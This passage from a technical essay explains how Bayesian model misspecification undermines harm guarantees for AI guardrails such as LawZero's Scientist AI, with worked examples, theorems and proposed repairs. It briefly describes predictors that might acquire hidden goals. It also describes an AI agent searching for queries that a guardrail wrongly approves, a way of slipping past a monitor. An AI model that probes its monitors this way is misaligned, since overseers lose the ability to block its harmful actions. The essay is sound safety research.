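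Suitable knowledge about the error can be hard to get. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) makes this point about the slope conditions and proposes fixing the total error over a range of inputs instead. In the machine example, its method estimates β as exactly 0.65 when the analyst sets the total error to −0.6035. But that number is the true total loss to friction, which an analyst would not normally know without already knowing β.

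A discrepancy term is more reliable for predictions within the range of the data, since these depend only on the sum of simulator and error. With a Gaussian process, predictions for the machine at effort x = 1.5 were accurate and improved with more data. At x = 6, outside the observed range of 0 to 4, more data didn't help, and O'Hagan warns that predictions get worse at higher effort. Extrapolating safely requires knowing how the error behaves outside that range. Far from the data, the Gaussian process has no such information, so the forecast falls back on the simulator, and its interval may still be too narrow.

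## What misspecification does to safety guarantees for an AI world model

Some AI safety researchers want to use Bayesian posteriors to decide which actions an AI system may take. Their guarantees assume that a true theory of the world is among the candidates. If it isn't, nearly all the posterior probability can end up on a theory that leaves out a rare hazard, and the system will then approve actions it should block.

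### The Scientist AI proposal

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system of this kind called the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe its two main parts, a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator that gives the probability that a statement is true. The estimator's target is the Bayesian posterior given the training data.

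LawZero wants the estimator to have no goals, so training never rewards its answers for their effects on the world. The training data also separate facts from claims. A web page that claims the Earth is flat enters the data as a record that someone made that claim, and the estimator has to infer whether it is true. If the internet filled up with such pages, the estimator would learn more about the people who write them without necessarily becoming more confident that the Earth is flat.

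The system could answer scientific questions and serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, the system would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability were too high.

### A bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose that a guardrail use the highest harm forecast among the theories that are still plausible. If the guardrail instead averaged the theories' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities, a true theory with little weight would barely affect the average.

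To find those theories, the system ranks all of them by posterior probability. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose the true theory has a positive prior probability, and α is smaller than δ times that prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

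true probability of harm ≤ largest probability of harm predicted within the set

For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. The observations don't have to be independent.

The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which depends on how well the other theories predict the data compared with the true one. If g is the true theory and p any other, their likelihood ratio on the next observation satisfies

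E_g[p(Y)/g(Y)] = Σ g(y) · p(y)/g(y) ≤ 1

so the inverse posterior never rises in expectation. A quantity that is never negative and never rises in expectation has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The true theory's posterior therefore stays above δ times its prior with probability at least 1 − δ. That keeps the true theory in the set, and the highest forecast in the set is at least as high as the true one.

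Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among 10 arms, like the levers of slot machines. Each arm had up to 10 features, and its average reward was the number of its features that were on a hidden list. A reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the episode, so the agent's goal of earning high rewards conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

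With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average forecast. For actions with a true harm probability of one half, a large α usually made the guardrail underestimate that probability.

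The hidden list was always one of the agent's 1,024 candidates, each with the same prior probability. The experiment therefore tests how cautious the guardrail is when the theorem's main assumption holds, but not what happens when the hidden list is not among the candidates.

### How a rare hazard drops out

Suppose a kind of action causes serious harm once in 1,000 uses, and the guardrail blocks any action with a harm probability above 1 in 10,000. The system has two theories with equal priors, and neither is true. The cautious theory gives the correct probability of this harm. The other puts it at one in a million, but predicts everyday data better by an average of 0.01 nats per observation.

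With α = 0.01, the cautious theory stays in the set until the odds against it exceed 99 to 1. This typically takes

ln(99)/0.01 ≈ 460 observations

After that, the highest harm forecast in the set is one in a million, so the guardrail approves the action even though its true risk is ten times the limit.

An accident is 1,000 times as probable under the cautious theory, so observing one would favor that theory by 6.9 nats, enough to offset about 690 everyday observations. But while the guardrail blocks the action, the data contain no accidents. Once the guardrail allows the action, the first accident restores the cautious theory only if it happens within several hundred observations. The chance of that is about even if one such action is taken per observation. Even if accidents enter the data at their true rate, the cautious theory loses in the long run, because the other theory gains about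 10 nats per 1,000 observations on everyday data and loses only about 6 on the hazard.

The proof of the harm bound fails here because neither theory generated the data. In the two-coin example, the 0.4 coin's probability for a toss, divided by the 0.6 coin's, is 2/3 on heads and 3/2 on tails. This ratio averages 1.08 if the coin is fair, whereas it would average exactly 1 if the 0.6 coin were the true one. Because the average is above 1, the inverse posterior can rise in expectation, so nothing keeps a candidate's posterior above a minimum.

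Bengio and colleagues note that when the truth is not among the candidates and the observations are independent, the posterior converges to the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The harm bound doesn't hold for those theories. KL divergence averages errors over all observations, so treating a 1-in-1,000 hazard as 1 in a million increases a theory's divergence by only about 0.006 nats per observation. The nearest theory can therefore underestimate a rare harm a thousandfold. The earlier bound on total log loss doesn't prevent this, as the earthquake forecasts showed.

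### What the 2026 safety argument covers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, which is that training might accidentally produce a predictor with hidden goals. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. They argue that both should be small, but neither can be computed directly in practice.

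To show why R might be small, the paper describes a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, independently of the others, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

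This argument measures harm by the posterior's forecasts. In the two-theory example, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would approve the hazardous action but would not count as dangerous under this argument. Bengio and colleagues state that safety is relative to the posterior, and that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep total risk acceptable, and they measure that risk by the posterior too. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

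Errors can be coordinated even when every answer matches the posterior. If the posterior itself misses a hazard, every answer about that hazard is wrong in the same direction. The argument that coordinated errors are rare doesn't cover this case, because it assumes they would need many separate deviations from the posterior.

### Can anyone check that the truth is included?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online commentary on the 2024 bound, argues that nobody can independently verify the bound's main assumption, that the candidates include a true theory. To confirm it, a developer would have to show that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm might occur, which is close to what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The commentary adds that the bound has no weaker version that would still hold if the assumption fails.

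One reply is to broaden the set of theories. The 2026 paper allows theories of any length in words, mathematics and computer code, and notes that every known scientific model can be written this way. This makes it more plausible that the set contains a true theory, but that theory's prior might be tiny, because the prior shrinks exponentially with description length. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe would start with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For δ = 1%, the harm bound would then need an α below about 10⁻³⁰³. The plausible set would be enormous and would probably contain theories that predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues listed such excessive caution as an open problem in 2024.

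They also suggested working with partial theories, such as an account of how one particular action could go wrong, which is a more promising reply. For the bound to hold for an action, the set needs only one theory that predicts at least as much harm as occurs, and that theory can be wrong about everything else. The commentary's claim that there is no fallback is therefore too pessimistic. But nobody has proved that such a theory would keep enough posterior weight, and the cautious theory in the example above didn't keep enough.

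The 2026 paper also recommends safety margins, and abstaining when uncertainty is large. The margins are meant to cover the difference between the predictor's answers and the exact posterior, so they would not cover a posterior that is itself wrong by a factor of 1,000. A posterior that has concentrated on one theory also doesn't look uncertain, so it wouldn't trigger abstention. Bengio and colleagues note that abstaining can be risky in some settings, too.

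### Infra-Bayesian learning

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced a different approach, called infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. It replaces exact theories with looser ones that are easier to satisfy. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) analyzes a version in which a model assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The model is true if the real distribution always lies in the set, even if that distribution changes over time or depends on the learner's past behavior. A household robot, for example, could have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for what people will do.

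For the coin, one such model puts the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 on every toss. This includes a fair coin, so the learner has no reason to settle on either extreme. The learner judges each option by its worst case, so it values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 40 cents. If another model in the class narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, that model is also true, and it raises the ticket's worst-case value to 45 cents.

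Appel and Kosoy define a learner's regret as the reward that the best action guarantees under a true model minus the reward the learner gets. In environments with a limited number of states and actions, they prove that total regret grows roughly like √T over T episodes, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. If several models are true, the learner does about as well as the most favorable one guarantees.

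Using sets of distributions relaxes realizability but doesn't remove it, because the real distribution must still lie inside one of the sets. A hazard that no set includes remains unaccounted for. Low regret also permits some disasters. If a disaster reduces reward by at most one unit, regret of √T over T rounds would allow about 100 disasters in 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) leaves open when a similar problem has efficient algorithms.

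Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent chose between two arms that gave rewards 30% and 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the 70% arm sometimes also carried a penalty of 1,000 units. The agent treated safe and risky worlds as possibilities to guard against, without assigning them probabilities.

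When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 1% on risky worlds had a rate of 65%, but one with the correct prior of 99% also had a rate of 4%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. These results show that a bad prior can lead to more catastrophes and that caution can increase regret, but they don't test misspecification, because the true world was always among the Bayesian agent's candidates.

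### Neural networks that approximate the posterior

No computer could calculate an exact posterior over theories of the whole world. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, which trains a neural network in advance to estimate posterior probabilities so that it can answer later queries quickly. In many applications, the network is trained on simulations from the candidate models.

If every candidate is wrong, real data may look unlike any of these simulations. For the two coins, practically all simulated runs of 100 tosses have between 20 and 80 heads. Bayes' rule gives a definite posterior after 95 heads, but a network trained on those runs could output almost anything, because its training data included nothing similar. The network's error can then add to the error of the misspecified posterior.

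Patrick Cannon, Daniel Ward and Sebastian Schmon studied this problem in 2022, using neural networks that infer the parameters of scientific simulators. Misspecification severely damaged the results, and none of the remedies they tried worked in every case. In 2021, Marvin Schmitt and colleagues had proposed a warning signal based on comparing the network's internal summary of the real data with its summaries of simulated data. Such a signal can detect unfamiliar data, but it would not detect a hazard missing from the model if that hazard has left no trace in the data.

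According to the 2026 safety argument, with enough computation, the predictor should rarely be confident when the exact posterior is not. But this expectation holds on average over typical queries, so a few bad answers can remain. An AI agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve may find the queries that produce them.

### Which repairs and checks would help

The table uses the two-theory example to compare the repairs roughly. It shows when the cautious theory typically drops out of the guardrail's set if no accident has happened.

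| Change to the analysis | When the cautious theory drops out |
|---|---|
| None | After 460 observations |
| Prior of 99% on the cautious theory | After 920 observations |
| α of one in a million instead of 0.01 | After 1,380 observations |
| Tempered posterior with w = 1/4 | After 1,840 observations |
| Coarsened posterior with a = 100 | Never |
| Cut posterior that uses only records of the hazardous action | After 4,600 accident-free uses |

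A developer could begin by cutting the feedback from everyday data, so that only records of an action and its outcomes affect the estimate of its risk. A theory that ignores accidents would then no longer benefit from predicting the weather better. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 4,600 uses without an accident is only about 1%, so the cautious theory would rarely drop out by mistake. But the method needs accident records, which don't exist for new kinds of harm. It may also be hard to separate one hazard from the rest of a theory written in ordinary language.

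The developer could also limit the total weight of the data by coarsening. With a = 100, the cautious theory's typical posterior never falls below about 27%. But a system that counts all its data as fewer than 100 observations can't learn a detailed model of the world. The developer might therefore use the coarsened weights only in the guardrail and keep the ordinary posterior for other questions.

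A robust loss can make the problem worse, because it discounts outliers, and an accident looks like an outlier under a theory that gives it almost no probability. With the density-power loss and β = 0.5, an accident would favor the cautious theory by only about 0.06 instead of 6.9. A predictively oriented posterior is more useful here. By a rough calculation, if accidents appear in the data at their true rate, it would leave the cautious theory with a weight of 10% or more, enough to keep it in the set. But recomputing it with every new observation would take a great deal of computation for a large AI system. Bagging would also be computationally demanding, and resampling can't add an accident that isn't in the data.

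The developer should then check the theories against incident records that were not used to fit them, separately for each kind of harm. A check on overall accuracy would miss the hazard. Even a well-chosen check needs about 30,000 accident-free uses to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, and nobody can run that test for a harm that must not happen even once.

For harms without records, the remaining option is to assume that the forecast may be wrong. A worst-case rule could use the highest probability within a KL divergence of 0.006 nats of the forecast. This would raise a forecast of one in a million to the true rate of 1 in 1,000, and the guardrail would block the hazardous action. But it would also raise a forecast of one in a billion to about 1 in 2,000, so the guardrail would block almost everything else. Experts could instead set a minimum risk for certain kinds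 of untested action, much as an engineer can specify where a simulator is likely to be wrong. That would block fewer harmless actions, but the experts would have to know which kinds of action to list.
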